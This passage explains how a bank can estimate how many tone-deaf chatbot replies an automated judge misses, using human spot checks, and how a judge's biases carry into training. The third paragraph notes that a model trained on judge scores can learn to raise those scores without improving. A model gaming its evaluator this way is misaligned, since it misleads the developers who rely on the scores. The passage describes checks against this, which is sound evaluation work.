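Suppose a bank has 10,000 replies, of which 500 are tone-deaf. A judge finds 48% of those, or 240, and flags another 360 by mistake. The bank's raters check the 600 flagged replies, then read 400 of the other 9,400. They should find about 11 more faults, which suggests that the judge missed roughly 260. The margin of error is wide, from about 110 to 410, but the bank now knows that its real total is well above 240, after reading a tenth of the replies. (The 48% comes from errors in stories and advice, so a real bank would have to measure its own judge.)

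Checks of this kind matter most when the judge's scores become training data. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, points out that a judge's cultural leanings then pass into the next model and into the rankings developers use to compare models. In the tone training described earlier, the automated judge's scores showed more than twice the improvement that human ratings did. Developers should collect a new human sample after each round of training, because a model can learn to raise the judge's scores in ways that the previous sample wouldn't reveal.

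Human raters miss things too. Three graduate students may approve a thank-you that a man in his sixties would find insulting, and a model judge calibrated on their scores will approve it as well. If most of the bank's customers are over sixty, some of its raters should be over sixty too.
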